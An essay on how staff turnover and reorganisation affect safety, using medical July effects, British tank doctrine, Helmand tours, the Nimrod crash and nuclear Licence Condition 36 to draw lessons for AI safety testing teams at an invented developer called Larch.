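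Supervision may explain why the effect is so small, since the trainees change in July but the senior doctors and nurses stay. Huckman and Barro found almost no rise in deaths in the fifth of major teaching hospitals with the most senior doctors per trainee. This evidence is modest because the difference was not clear when they compared the better-staffed half with the rest. Zogg and colleagues also suggest that senior staff may be more vigilant in July and trainees more cautious.

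If extra vigilance protects patients, they may be at greater risk when it ends. *A Nationwide Study of the "July Effect" Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* found that the odds of severe bleeding after childbirth were higher in the first half of the training year than in the second, and highest from October to December. One suggested reason is that trainees have more autonomy and less supervision by then. The study covered only teaching hospitals, so the season itself could also be responsible. Still, an AI safety team might run a similar risk if it watches its recruits closely for a month and then stops.

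The evidence that newcomers are slower is more consistent. *July Phenomenon Impacts Efficiency of Emergency Care* (Bahl and Hixson, 2019) reports that trainees in one emergency department saw 15.8% more patients in May and June than in July and August. A hospital can absorb some of this slowness by making patients wait or stay longer, but an AI developer with a fixed release date can't extend the testing, so the same slowness is likely to mean fewer tests or less time to think about them.

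### Errors and accidents

Deaths are also the last outcome to change if colleagues catch most mistakes. Zogg and colleagues list four studies in which near misses, medication errors or other undesirable events became more common after the changeover. One, by Haller and colleagues, looked only at anaesthetic procedures that trainees carried out, and adjusted for how closely seniors supervised them, so it is more convincing than studies that compare whole hospitals, where many patients never depend on a trainee.

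Fatal errors are harder to trace to newcomers. A study of more than 60 million American death certificates, described in *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety*, found that deaths from medication errors spiked in July. Death certificates don't record how long the person who made the error had been in the job, so the link to new doctors is inferred from the date.

Outside medicine, Krueger and Mas found that tyre quality fell at a Firestone factory that brought in replacement workers during a strike. Huckman and Barro point out that this finding doesn't separate the effect of the replacements' inexperience from that of the workforce's anger. If an AI developer's staff resign in protest, the people who remain may likewise be both less experienced and less willing to cooperate.

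According to Psychiatric News (2011), Young and colleagues found little evidence to show whether the harm from the hospital changeover comes from inexperience, poor supervision or the loss of "system knowledge", meaning knowledge of how a particular hospital works. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training helps an inexperienced tester, but a skilled tester from another company still has to learn who can stop a launch at Larch. An editorial published with the review suggested staggering trainees' start dates, which would help with all three problems because fewer people would be new at the same time.

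### Why one departure can matter more than ten

Suppose Larch has 20 testers and a full round of tests takes them two weeks. If ten leave, the other ten will need four weeks or have to skip half the tests. Everyone will notice, and someone at the release meeting will probably ask for more time.

Now suppose only one person leaves, but she is the only one who understands the system that runs the biology tests. The other 19 finish everything else almost on time. A month later, an update changes the format of the model's answers, and the biology system starts marking correct answers as wrong. It still produces a score, which is reassuringly low. The report for the release meeting is complete, so nobody asks for more time.

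Organisations can protect themselves against departures by having more than one person who knows each system. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, and people leave independently, the chance of losing everyone who knows a system falls from 20% with one person to 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

But people often leave together. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other staff changes, such as transfers and dismissals, stronger than any they found between turnover and performance. They attribute it to contagion. When colleagues find better jobs, others realise they could too, and having to take on the leavers' work makes staying less attractive. A shared cause, such as a bad manager or a rival's recruitment drive, would produce the same pattern.

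To see how this affects Larch's precautions, suppose one year in ten is bad. Each person has a 65% chance of leaving in a bad year and a 15% chance in any other year, so the average is still 20%.

| People who know the system | Chance of losing them all in a year, if they leave independently | Chance if departures cluster in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% |

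With three people, clustered departures make the loss nearly four times as likely. Larch would be safer if the three worked for different managers, because one quarrel would then be less likely to drive them all out. Written instructions also help because they remain when staff leave, though they won't include the knowledge of the tester who reran the chemistry questions.

In government, collective exits often follow elections. Huckman and Barro cite Boylan's research on US Attorneys' offices, where 40% of the turnover between 1969 and 1999 came in a president's first year in office, although those years made up only about a fifth of the period.

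An election date is at least known in advance, so an organisation has time to prepare. Hospitals can also prepare every summer, so the July figures probably understate what a sudden walkout would do. But notice only helps if managers use it well. A leaver who spends the last month writing a long document may leave out things that seemed too obvious to mention. If the successor instead runs the biology tests alone while the leaver watches, they can find the gaps while the leaver is still there to fill them.

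### What newcomers bring

An organisation that never changed its staff would also have problems. In March's simulation, moderate turnover could keep an organisation's shared knowledge accurate when the world changed. Experienced people can also burn out. Huckman and Barro describe Barry Staw's argument that in stressful jobs, skill at first improves faster than effort declines, but burnout later reverses this. For example, a tester in her sixth year of reading instructions for making poisons may know more than her replacement but check less carefully.

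Turnover has a negative correlation of 0.23 with innovation, which is hard to reconcile with several theorists' argument that turnover should help most in work that depends on new ideas. Inventive people may leave organisations that ignore them, in which case the departures would be a symptom rather than a cause, but the correlation doesn't support getting rid of people to encourage new thinking.

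Growth has the advantage of bringing in new people without requiring anyone to leave. If Larch has never employed a virologist, hiring one lets it write tests that nobody there could write before, and the existing testers can still explain how the software works. A newcomer may also ask why every test of an AI agent stops after 50 steps, and learn that two years ago no model could get any further. The experienced staff knew the reason so well that they hadn't noticed it was out of date. Larch could collect such questions by asking every recruit, after a month, to list whatever seemed strange.

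### Replacing a leader

Losing a leader differs from losing a specialist because most of the technical knowledge stays. In the 2013 analysis by Hancock and colleagues, the correlation between turnover and performance was −0.08 for managers, against −0.03 overall. Both correlations are small, but they suggest that manager turnover does some harm. In the Silicon Valley study, by contrast, bringing in an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference to a company's risk of failure as long as the employment model stayed the same, although that estimate was rough.

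Sociologists studied the question early on in baseball, where a team can replace its manager and keep its players. In 1963 Oscar Grusky compared 16 professional teams and found that those which changed managers more often tended to have worse records. Grusky thought that failure led to dismissals and that dismissals disrupted the team further. William Gamson and Norman Scotch replied a year later that the manager might make little difference to results, and that owners dismissed him as a ritual to satisfy the fans. An AI developer that dismisses its head of safety after an accident may be performing the same ritual, especially if the successor doesn't get more testing time or computers.

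Replacing a leader makes more sense when the leader is the obstacle. Suppose Larch's testers find serious faults, but their head holds the reports back for weeks to avoid arguments with the product team. The testers already have the skills they need, so a successor who forwards reports the same day could improve safety performance almost at once. Before replacing the head, Larch can check for such delays by comparing the date testers recorded each fault with the date someone able to delay the release heard about it. It should also find out how many testers would leave if their head did.

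## What armies show about reform and adaptation

Armies change leaders often because most officers move to a new post every few years. They also reorganise whole forces based on a guess about the next war. Nobody can properly test that guess in peacetime, but once a war begins, an enemy may expose a bad one within weeks. A safety team, by contrast, could go years without finding out that its reform was a mistake. Armies are therefore useful for studying the effects of restructuring, although any lessons for AI developers and safety institutes again come from another field.

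### Guessing before a war and learning during one

Researchers usually call a major change in how an army fights "innovation" in peacetime and "adaptation" in wartime. Generals who design a new kind of tank division in 1935 are innovating, while a brigade that changes its patrol routes after an ambush is adapting and will soon know whether the new routes are safer.

The innovators have much less evidence to go on. Military Strategy Magazine quotes a description of their task as guessing how well new ideas and equipment will do in battle. Small wars don't necessarily help them guess. *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, in Small Wars Journal, points out that American forces have used recent innovations with great success, but not in the kind of war they designed them for.

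Innovation and adaptation also depend on different things. In *Winning the Next War*, the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime innovation needs respected senior officers who have a new theory of how to win and open a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it. American naval aviation developed this way. Peacetime innovation is slow because the younger officers have to rise through the ranks before they can run anything.

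Rosen thought the key step in wartime is to redefine what counts as success, so that people know what to learn about. For example, a navy that counts the submarines it sinks will send its destroyers out hunting, while one that counts the cargo ships that reach port will use destroyers to escort convoys. Similarly, a safety team that counts completed tests can improve its figures every month without finding any more faults.

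For a long time, researchers paid little attention to military innovations that did harm. In a 2006 review of the field, Adam Grissom found that they tacitly counted a change as an innovation only if it made an army more effective. Research using that definition could not show that innovation can be dangerous. Tuck (2023) notes in an essay for the US Army War College that the political scientist Barry Posen had warned in the 1980s against valuing either innovation or stability for its own sake.

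### How a reform can weaken an army

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist, tried to explain when innovation backfires. He set out his theory in a dissertation, *Military Magic* (Kuo, 2022), and published a version of it in *International Security* that year as "Dangerous Changes".

Senior officers may gamble on a radically new capability when a government gives their army more to do while cutting its money and troops. They can't perform their tasks with the forces they have, and the new capability promises to do far more with far less. Because money is short, they fund it by running down older capabilities before anyone has shown that the new one works.

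When war comes, the army discovers that the new capability can't carry out its missions alone. Losing the older capabilities leaves gaps the enemy can exploit, and combat units have to relearn the old methods while fighting.

People may be acting reasonably at each step, since an officer who refuses to gamble still has an impossible list of tasks, and one who keeps the old units has no money for new ones. But pressure also affects what people are willing to believe. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists reasons why American officials expect too much of new weapons. They underestimate how long projects take, notice evidence that supports their hopes, and compete with other services for money. Some programme managers also exaggerate to get funding.

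The same pressure could arise at Larch, the invented developer. Suppose its safety team has to test twice as many models with a third fewer people. The team's head buys an automated system sold as covering everything, and pays for it by laying off the biology specialists. Six months later, the system misses a fault that any of those specialists would have recognised.

### British and German tanks

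Kuo tested his theory on three pairs of cases. In the best known, he compared how the British and German armies developed tank forces between 1919 and 1939 and how they then fought each other in North Africa.

After the First World War, the British army faced the combination of growing tasks and shrinking means that the theory describes. It had to garrison the empire at its largest, and Britain also guaranteed Germany's western borders under the Locarno treaties of 1925. Yet within two years of the armistice the government had cut the army from about 3.5 million men to fewer than 400,000, and until 1932 it told the armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years.

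J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, two officers who were also prolific writers, proposed that fast tanks, fighting almost alone, should drive round an enemy army and paralyse its headquarters. They expected a small force of this kind to save money by doing the work of many infantry divisions. In 1927 the army set up an Experimental Mechanised Force to try out such ideas.

The exercises did not settle much. Tanks often broke down, and umpires had to decide how many of them an imaginary anti-tank gun would have destroyed. In 1934 a mixed force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery failed to complete a raid. The organisers had made the task very hard, and many tank officers blamed the force's commander. The failure strengthened those who wanted the tanks to operate separately, although it could have prompted tank officers to practise working with infantry and artillery.

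Historians have revised the account, long accepted by readers of Liddell Hart, that generals resistant to change held back the tank. Tuck, drawing on Kuo, calls British doctrine of the period radical. He thinks its weakness was that it relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms, in which infantry, artillery and tanks protect one another in the same attack.

Germany's army had limited resources at first. The Treaty of Versailles capped it at 100,000 men and banned it from owning tanks. But it was preparing mainly for one kind of war, on land against Germany's neighbours, and after 1933 Hitler's government gave it a lot of money. Its officers kept the combined methods of 1918 and added tanks and radios to them. A panzer division had its own motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. Much of the rest of the army changed very little. According to Tuck, the German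 army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First.

### The test in the desert

The British and German armies met in Libya and Egypt in 1941. German gunners hid anti-tank guns in the sand, and German tanks sometimes withdrew to draw the British towards the guns. The British tanks often charged with little artillery or infantry support, although artillery could have shelled the guns from a distance. In Operation Battleaxe, a three-day attack that June, the British lost about 90 tanks and the Germans about a dozen. A year later, after defeating the British at Gazala, the Germans captured the port of Tobruk and took more than 30,000 prisoners.

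The British then improved. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein in October 1942, General Bernard Montgomery spent weeks training his troops to attack together. Hundreds of guns opened the battle, and infantry and engineers went ahead to clear paths through the minefields for the tanks. After 12 days the German and Italian forces retreated. The attack looked much like one from 1918, which fits the last step of Kuo's theory, in which units recover older methods.

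The British might have done better that year even with their old tactics, because other things changed too. Until late June 1942, German commanders had been reading the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo, which described British plans. They lost this source just before the British began to hold their ground. At El Alamein, Montgomery had about twice as many tanks as his enemy, some of them new American Shermans, and the Germans were short of fuel.

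Numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the British also had more tanks at Gazala, where they lost. The desert campaign is good evidence that tanks without support were vulnerable, since the same problem recurred in battle after battle. It is weaker evidence that the shortage of money and troops caused the mistake. Fuller had been promoting tank warfare since 1918, and his ideas might have appealed to a wealthy army too, which is hard to rule out with only two armies to compare.

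### A division designed for nuclear war

Another of Kuo's comparisons is closer to an ordinary restructuring. In the 1950s President Eisenhower cut the US Army and relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union. The army responded by reorganising its divisions for an atomic battlefield. It abolished the regiments and battalions in its infantry divisions and gave each division five "battle groups", which could spread out so that a single bomb would not destroy them all. People called this the pentomic division.

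The design removed a layer of command, so a division commander had to direct more units at once, and the battle groups were awkward to control. In the early 1960s the army replaced it with the ROAD structure, which brought back battalions under brigade headquarters.

The army never fought a war with pentomic divisions. It found the faults through exercises and its commanders' complaints, which shows that peacetime feedback can be enough to reverse a bad reform. The reversal still took about five years, and if war had come in that time, the army would have had to fight with a structure it later abandoned.

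### What innovation costs, and what a trial is worth

Reforms have drawbacks even when an army has plenty of money. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) discusses an American plan to stay ahead of rivals through new technology. Andrews and Macdonald expected important gains but worried that troops would lose the skills they had built up over a decade of fighting insurgents. New equipment also brings new weaknesses, as when drones depend on satellites that an enemy can jam. Many projects cost a lot and produce nothing useful. Encouraging independent thinking can weaken the chain of command, and leaders may buy technology before they have a strategy for using it.

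A safety team that has an AI model read its test transcripts would face some of these drawbacks. The team could check far more transcripts, but anything that fooled the model would get past the team. Its members might also lose the habit of reading transcripts themselves.

An organisation that keeps its old tests running during a change can also compare them with the new ones. How much this helps depends on how well people interpret the results. In an invented example, Larch's old method finds 60% of serious faults. A new method would find 90% if it works and 20% if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Larch can run both methods for six months, with its staff divided between them, and then choose one for the next 18 months. During the trial, Larch finds only 50% of faults.

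| What Larch does | Faults found over two years |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old method | 60% |
| Switches at once | 55% |
| Runs a trial that always gives the right answer | 69% |
| Runs a trial that gives the right answer three times in four | 62% |
| Runs a trial no better than a coin toss | 56% |
| Runs a trial and declares success whatever happens | 54% |

A reliable trial is well worth running, but one that gives the right answer only three times in four is barely better than leaving things alone. The worst choice is to run a trial whose result can't change the decision, because Larch then spends resources on it and learns nothing. British tank officers came close to this in 1934, when they blamed a failed exercise on its commander.

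Switching early would look better if newer models were making the old method obsolete, but Larch would still need the trial to find out whether the new method was an improvement.

Frequent change does not show that an organisation is adapting well. Tuck cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose research on failure linked better results with more stability. People who made fewer changes also tended to ask "why" more often and test their ideas more rigorously. This may be only because careful people change course less, rather than because stability makes people careful.

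An army that adopts a new technology first may also lose its advantage quickly. According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues in *Innovation and Adaptation in War* that enemies soon copy or counter a new technology. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both have drones. If Tattar is right, an army gains more from being able to keep adjusting than from any single reform.

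### Six-month tours in Helmand

British troops went into Helmand, a province in southern Afghanistan, in 2006. They expected to provide security while others built up local government and services, but they were soon fighting for control of the province. According to *Back from the Brink* (Farrell, 2013), they came close to a serious defeat and then adapted gradually from 2007.

Theo Farrell's earlier article, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Improving in War* (2010), used military plans, reports and interviews to trace how successive brigades changed their methods between 2006 and 2009. At first the brigades tried different ways of using force against the Taliban, but later they put more effort into protecting and influencing the population.

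Little of this adaptation required restructuring. Armies may improve through major reorganisation, through small changes, or simply by carrying out their existing routines more thoroughly, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, which draws on Farrell's work. This is useful to consider before restructuring a safety team. If testers are missing faults because they skip steps when rushed, merging them with another team won't help.

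Each brigade stayed only six months. The American writer Bing West, quoted in *Are we a learning organisation?*, said that for several years each new regiment tried a different approach. Soldiers had barely got to know the villages, the local leaders and the Taliban's habits when they went home. Farrell told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the British kept losing what they had learned and having to learn it again.

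Suppose a brigade gains 30 points of local knowledge at a steady rate during a six-month tour, and its successor inherits half of what it knew at the end. After several tours, each brigade starts with about 30 points and leaves with 60, so the average is 45. Doubling the tour to a year doubles the average to 90. Better handovers could also raise the average to 90 with six-month tours, if successors inherited 71% instead of half.

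People learn fastest at the start of a tour, so longer tours would help less than this, and tired soldiers also make mistakes. Rotation also helps because a new commander has no stake in the last one's plan. The army might have kept that benefit and lost less knowledge by leaving some intelligence officers and local advisers in place when the brigades changed.

Even a brigade that learned quickly had too few soldiers for such a large province. By 2009, West says, the consensus was to clear and hold a few populated areas. The pressure on the British eased when 10,000 American marines arrived, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from better methods rather than from the extra troops.

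### Ukraine's corps

Ukraine has reorganised its army during a war. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites the Russian invasion of 2022 as an example of how war can speed up changes in military organisation that would otherwise go through formal reviews and planning.

For the first three years of the full-scale war, Ukraine fought mainly with brigades of a few thousand soldiers each. Temporary headquarters directed whichever brigades were in their part of the front, so a brigade could serve under officers who hardly knew it and would soon hand it over. In February 2025 Ukraine began to replace this arrangement with permanent corps, each in charge of several brigades. A corps commander who will still have the same brigades next year has more reason to train them well and avoid needless losses.

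Some of the new corps grew out of units that had already proved themselves. The commanders of the Azov and 3rd Assault brigades, for instance, each took charge of a corps. This gave them and their experienced staff a chance to spread methods that had worked in battle.

The move to corps was difficult because the brigades were already holding different parts of a very long front. To bring a corps together, commanders had to pull brigades out of the line while the Russians were attacking, so many corps began with their brigades scattered. This transition loss came at a dangerous time, and a peacetime army would have avoided it. But waiting for peace would have meant fighting on with a system that Ukrainian officers had criticised for years.

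The effect of the reform is hard to isolate. Drones were changing the fighting from month to month, and Ukraine was short of infantry regardless of how its forces were organised. Comparing corps that had most of their brigades nearby with corps that did not would be more informative than comparing the whole front before and after 2025.

### When soldiers know what is wrong and nothing changes

An army can also learn the right lesson and do nothing about it. In 1960 and 1961, British troops fought insurgents in the Southern Cameroons, a territory that Britain administered on the border of Nigeria. The army recognised that its operations were failing, and units on the ground asked for different tactics but did not get them. By 1961 the insurgents held large areas and were a greater threat than a year before. Britain withdrew and handed the territory to the newly independent state of Cameroon.

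An army can learn how to fight better and still fail because its government doesn't act on the lessons. A government that is about to withdraw its troops has little reason to pay for a better campaign, however good its soldiers' reports are. A safety team could be in the same position if its testers have documented a fault three times but the only person who can delay the release has already promised it to customers. Reorganising the testers would then be a waste of effort.

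### What a safety team could borrow

These cases suggest some conditions under which reform is less dangerous, but the cases are few, and scholars chose them partly because something had clearly gone right or wrong.

An organisation should keep a proven capability until its replacement has passed a test it could have failed. Larch could keep two biology specialists to check a random sample of the automated system's results, without running every old test forever. If the specialists left, Larch would have trouble replacing them, just as the British needed months of fighting to recover skills their army had in 1918.

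The test also needs honest judges. Before it starts, Larch should write down which result would count as failure, so that nobody can blame the judges afterwards. People with no stake in the new method should also have a say. In George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), Kuo similarly argues that civilians can't leave such questions about defence to the military and have to work out the answers with it.

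People close to the problem need some freedom to act on what they see. The US Army calls its version mission command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, and subordinates may change how they carry it out when orders are late or no longer make sense. Adam Ropelewski's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (Modern War Institute, 2026) describes mission command as depending on competence and mutual trust. That makes it hard to introduce just after a merger, when people don't yet know one another. Larch could start small, for example by letting any tester spend two days on an odd result without asking permission.

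Tasks also have to match resources. This is the easiest condition for an outsider to check, since mandates and budgets are often public. If a safety institute has to cover more dangers with less money, and its director says a new method will make up for the shortfall, Kuo's theory gives reason to worry before there are any test results. The remedy may be to drop some tasks openly, though a minister may find that more embarrassing than a reorganisation.

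### Fighting without a verdict

The comparison with armies is weakest on feedback. After Battleaxe, the British could count the tanks they had lost. A safety team that misses a dangerous ability may never find out, either because nobody misuses the model or because the harm can't be traced back to it. In this respect a safety team is always like an army in peacetime, so its managers can believe in a failed reform for much longer than a wartime general can.

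The hidden-fault tests described earlier would give safety teams some feedback, but they are closer to an exercise than a battle, because the people who hide the faults can only include dangers they have thought of. The British exercises had a similar limit, since the umpires had to guess what an anti-tank gun would do.

Armies also get second chances that an AI developer may not get. The British lost Tobruk in June 1942 and won at El Alamein less than five months later. Better tests can't undo a grave accident, so relying on lessons from accidents is a poor plan for the worst dangers from AI, even if armies learn best in combat.

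When safety staff do get a clear verdict, it is likely to come from an accident, as it did for the Royal Air Force when it lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators then have to work out whether an earlier reorganisation contributed to the accident.

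## Accidents after reorganisation, and rules that guard against them

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Shortly afterwards, leaking fuel reached something hot and ignited. The crew couldn't reach the fire or put it out remotely. All 14 people on board died.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger beforehand. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that years of savings and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence had been a significant cause.

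The danger should have come to light in the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe to fly. A team at the ministry oversaw work on the safety case, mainly between 2001 and 2004, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did much of it. The finished case missed the risks that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave blamed individuals for this, but also thought the ministry had made their failures more likely.

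### From a savings target to a missed danger

A government defence review in 1998 led to a long series of reorganisations. In April 2000, the ministry merged the army's, navy's and air force's supply and maintenance organisations into one, the Defence Logistics Organisation, with 43,000 staff. Its first head, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a goal of cutting the cost of its work by 20% by 2005. He told the inquiry that he might equally have chosen 15% or 25%.

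Cowan did not assess the risks of this goal as a whole. He argued that managers would assess each measure when they proposed it. Haddon-Cave rejected this defence because hundreds of individually reasonable measures could still take up people's time and change their priorities.

The goal came on top of other savings. The government was reducing the defence budget by 3% over three years, and it expected a further 3% a year in efficiency savings. The ministry deducted expected savings from budgets in advance, so a team that failed to save ran out of money. By mid-2002, the logistics organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. When Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over that September, nearly half the time had gone and costs were down by only 5.6%. He sped up the programme, although British forces were already in Afghanistan and would soon invade Iraq. The organisation's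 2003 business plan listed 12 top-level risks, none of which concerned safety.

The ministry also changed who was responsible for safety. It set up about 100 project teams, each managing one type of equipment throughout its life. The leader of the Nimrod team had to deliver savings, support two wars and keep the aircraft airworthy. He was also the team's project engineer, as the rules allowed, so the person under pressure to deliver on time and within budget also judged whether the aircraft was safe. The 2003 letter that set out his authority had 31 paragraphs and dealt with airworthiness last.

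The ministry had also weakened the checks that might have caught the team's mistakes. In the 1990s, a senior officer called the Chief Engineer was responsible for the airworthiness of all RAF aircraft. He chaired formal reviews at which the officers in charge of each aircraft type had to justify its safety in person. One former official recalled that anyone who came unprepared would "get skinned alive". Five full-time auditors also visited the teams. The ministry abolished the Chief Engineer's post in 2000. His reviews stopped, and full airworthiness audits did not properly resume until late 2005. The officer who delegated airworthiness authority to the Nimrod team's leader had about 25 teams to oversee. The leader's immediate managers between 2002 and early 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, who could hardly check his engineering decisions.

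In April 2005, the ministry removed a tier of supervision above the project leaders. The Nimrod leader told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned". But the safety case was already complete by then, so this change can't have caused its mistakes. At most, it reduced the chance that someone would find them in the 17 months before the crash.

In July 1998, the ministry's own review of the Nimrod fleet reported low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". When Haddon-Cave visited the Nimrod's base ten years later, staff described much the same problems.

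Later inspections were more favourable. An audit in February 2004 called the Nimrod team's safety system "comprehensive and robust", and another in September 2005 found that most of the team's activities met the requirements. Audits in this period tended to focus on process and procedure, so a team that kept good training records and held useful meetings could do well in an audit even if it had approved a safety case that overlooked a fatal fire risk.

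### How much the reorganisation explains

The fire risk came from the aircraft's original design and from modifications completed by about 1989, not from the reorganisation. Nimrods therefore flew with it throughout the 1990s, when the Chief Engineer's reviews were, in Haddon-Cave's view, at their best. Those reviews did not remove the risk, so it is uncertain whether they would have removed it after 2000.

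The more defensible claim is that the ministry wasted a good opportunity. The safety case required people to go through the aircraft's hazards systematically, but they did this while their managers were preoccupied with savings and new contracts. A less distracted team, with an experienced engineer questioning its work, would have been more likely to notice the risk.

The effect of the reorganisation is harder to separate from that of the cuts, the wars and the age of the aircraft. The Nimrod's replacement was years late, so the ministry had to keep the aircraft, already nearly 30 years old in 1998, in service for longer than it had planned. About 100 teams went through the same reorganisation with different budgets and workloads. Comparing their safety cases might show whether poor work was associated with staff cuts, new reporting lines or both.

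*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaign page, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the start of the decline too late. It traces the decline to an RAF policy drawn up in 1987, which it says the Chief Engineer's own organisation continued through the 1990s despite regular warnings from internal audits. It also gives the Nimrod team's leader some credit for commissioning a safety case, since his predecessors should already have started one.

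The critics give no figures from these audits, so the starting date they propose is hard to assess. But some of Haddon-Cave's evidence supports the idea that the trouble began before the 1998 defence review. That July's warning described existing shortages. The ministry had spent much of the 1990s postponing bills it couldn't pay, and the RAF began losing flight safety staff after a restructuring in 1996.

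If the critics are right, the 1990s are a poor baseline, and abolishing the Chief Engineer's post mattered less than Haddon-Cave thought. The more basic cause would be a long shortage of money, much as in Kuo's theory of armies with too many tasks and too few resources. The reorganisation could still have made matters worse, because a department already short of engineers has little spare capacity when their managers are busy reorganising.

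### The reforms at the RAF and NASA

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. The most important was to create an independent regulator. In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, separate from the people who fly the aircraft and the teams that buy and maintain them.

Researchers at Loughborough University studied how the new system worked at RAF Waddington, a frontline base. They interviewed 30 people in early 2011 and 21 in 2016. Most thought the organisation had become safer, though few thought it was as safe as it should be. Across the RAF, staff submitted more than 1,000 error reports in the year after Haddon-Cave's review, compared with 10 in 2008 under an older reporting system. This increase suggests that people had become much more willing to report problems, rather than that problems had become more common. The number of reports then grew by about 10% a year.

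The reform also caused problems. Interviewees complained that checking work took staff away from doing it, and one repeated a joke that more people were "assuring than turning spanners". Some staff did two or three jobs at once. Many people in important safety posts had to qualify after they arrived, and they often got the posts because they were medically unfit to deploy. The base received many more reports but had few people with the time or skill to analyse them.

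The interviews are useful evidence about how the reform felt to staff, but weak evidence about accidents. They were with volunteers at one base, and the researcher who conducted them had worked there and taken part in the changes.

NASA had already tried a similar reform after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The accident's investigators found that the safety organisation "was not an effective voice for discussing technical issues". The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) quotes this finding as a lesson for British nuclear companies. The investigators recommended a technical authority that would set engineering requirements and decide on any exceptions. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

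NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. By 2007 it had switched to passing the authority through the directors of its research and flight centres to their engineering and safety staff. These staff are still funded separately from the projects they judge, and they can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. But a centre director also wants the centre's projects to succeed, so the staff are less independent than the investigators had asked for.

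The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. The shuttle had already flown 87 times without a fatal accident between the losses of Challenger and Columbia. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even if the reform had achieved nothing.

### Licence Condition 36

The RAF and NASA rebuilt their checks after people had died. An organisation can also assess how a planned change of structure or staffing would affect safety before making the change. Safety specialists call this procedure management of organisational change.

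Britain's nuclear industry has had to do this since April 2000, the month the Defence Logistics Organisation opened. The requirement, Licence Condition 36, followed incidents at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. The Ministry of Defence adopted a comparable rule only in 2006.

As a condition of its licence, any company licensed to run a nuclear site must have enough money and staff to operate safely, and must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. *Organisational change* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what ONR inspectors should look for.

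A company begins with a baseline, a record of the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs to manage nuclear safety. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum compares this to a safety case for the organisation. The forum thinks a company should assess the risks of changing the people who run a reactor as carefully as the risks of altering its cooling system. The baseline has to justify the organisation's size and structure, since the present arrangement may already be inadequate. According to ONR's *LC 36*, a guide to inspections, the people in each post must also realistically be able to do the work.

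Managers who propose a change grade it by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly. The details vary between companies, but ONR gives four categories as an illustration.

| Category | Possible loss of safety | Example | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, with effects on and off the site | Merging companies, or outsourcing a safety function on a large scale | Has to agree before the change goes ahead |
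| 2 | Significant, across much or all of a site | Making a large cut to a team with a safety role | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on reviewing the change first |
| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | Making a small cut to a team | Can inspect the company's register of changes |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Moving staff when their project ends | Can inspect the register |

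Managers can't have a reorganisation graded as less serious by promising precautions. If they could, a department planning to lose its only three specialists could promise to train replacements and call the change minor, and nobody would look closely at whether the training was likely to work.

Companies also can't divide a large change into small ones to avoid scrutiny, which ONR calls "salami slicing". If a reorganisation has many parts, the company should write an overarching proposal that considers their combined risk and how they affect each other. Cowan left out this kind of assessment. ONR doesn't expect companies to grade strategy papers, so a 20% savings target might not have received a grade, but someone would have had to consider the combined effect of the measures under it.

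The assessment covers the effects of both the new arrangement and the move to it. ONR advises managers to consult the affected staff, who often know things about their work that nobody else does. A qualified person who did not write the proposal then challenges its grade. For the most serious changes, the company also seeks advice from a nuclear safety committee.

If the change goes ahead, managers can introduce it in stages, stopping to check before they continue. They watch for early signs of trouble, such as overtime, unfinished training and a growing maintenance backlog, because an accident would come too late to be a useful warning. If the possible harm is great, they may keep the change reversible for a while. Afterwards they check whether it achieved its purpose. They should also review the combined effect of all recent changes, since five reorganisations could each be manageable but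 together leave a company with too few experienced people.

The procedure also covers changes at the top of the company, including the make-up of the board. Replacing one person with another in the same job doesn't normally trigger it, but several replacements in the same area should. It can cover a post that stays vacant for a long time, even if nobody decided to make a change.

### Softer rules for chemical plants

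British chemical companies have more freedom. Tait and Whitehead (2017), in *Organisational Change Management*, compared the rules for several dangerous industries. Companies that store the largest quantities of dangerous substances must send regulators a safety report and revise it if a change in management structure, staff numbers or use of contractors could significantly affect their ability to prevent a major accident. In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published guidance advising companies to prepare for a change, assess its risks, then introduce it and monitor the results.

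Nuclear companies receive similar advice, but here the law leaves the company to decide how to follow it. Tait and Whitehead point out that no strict regulations deal specifically with how the company manages a reorganisation. Unlike a nuclear company, it doesn't have to keep a baseline of posts and skills or grade each change. An inspector may therefore learn what the new structure is without having had the chance to question how the company got there.

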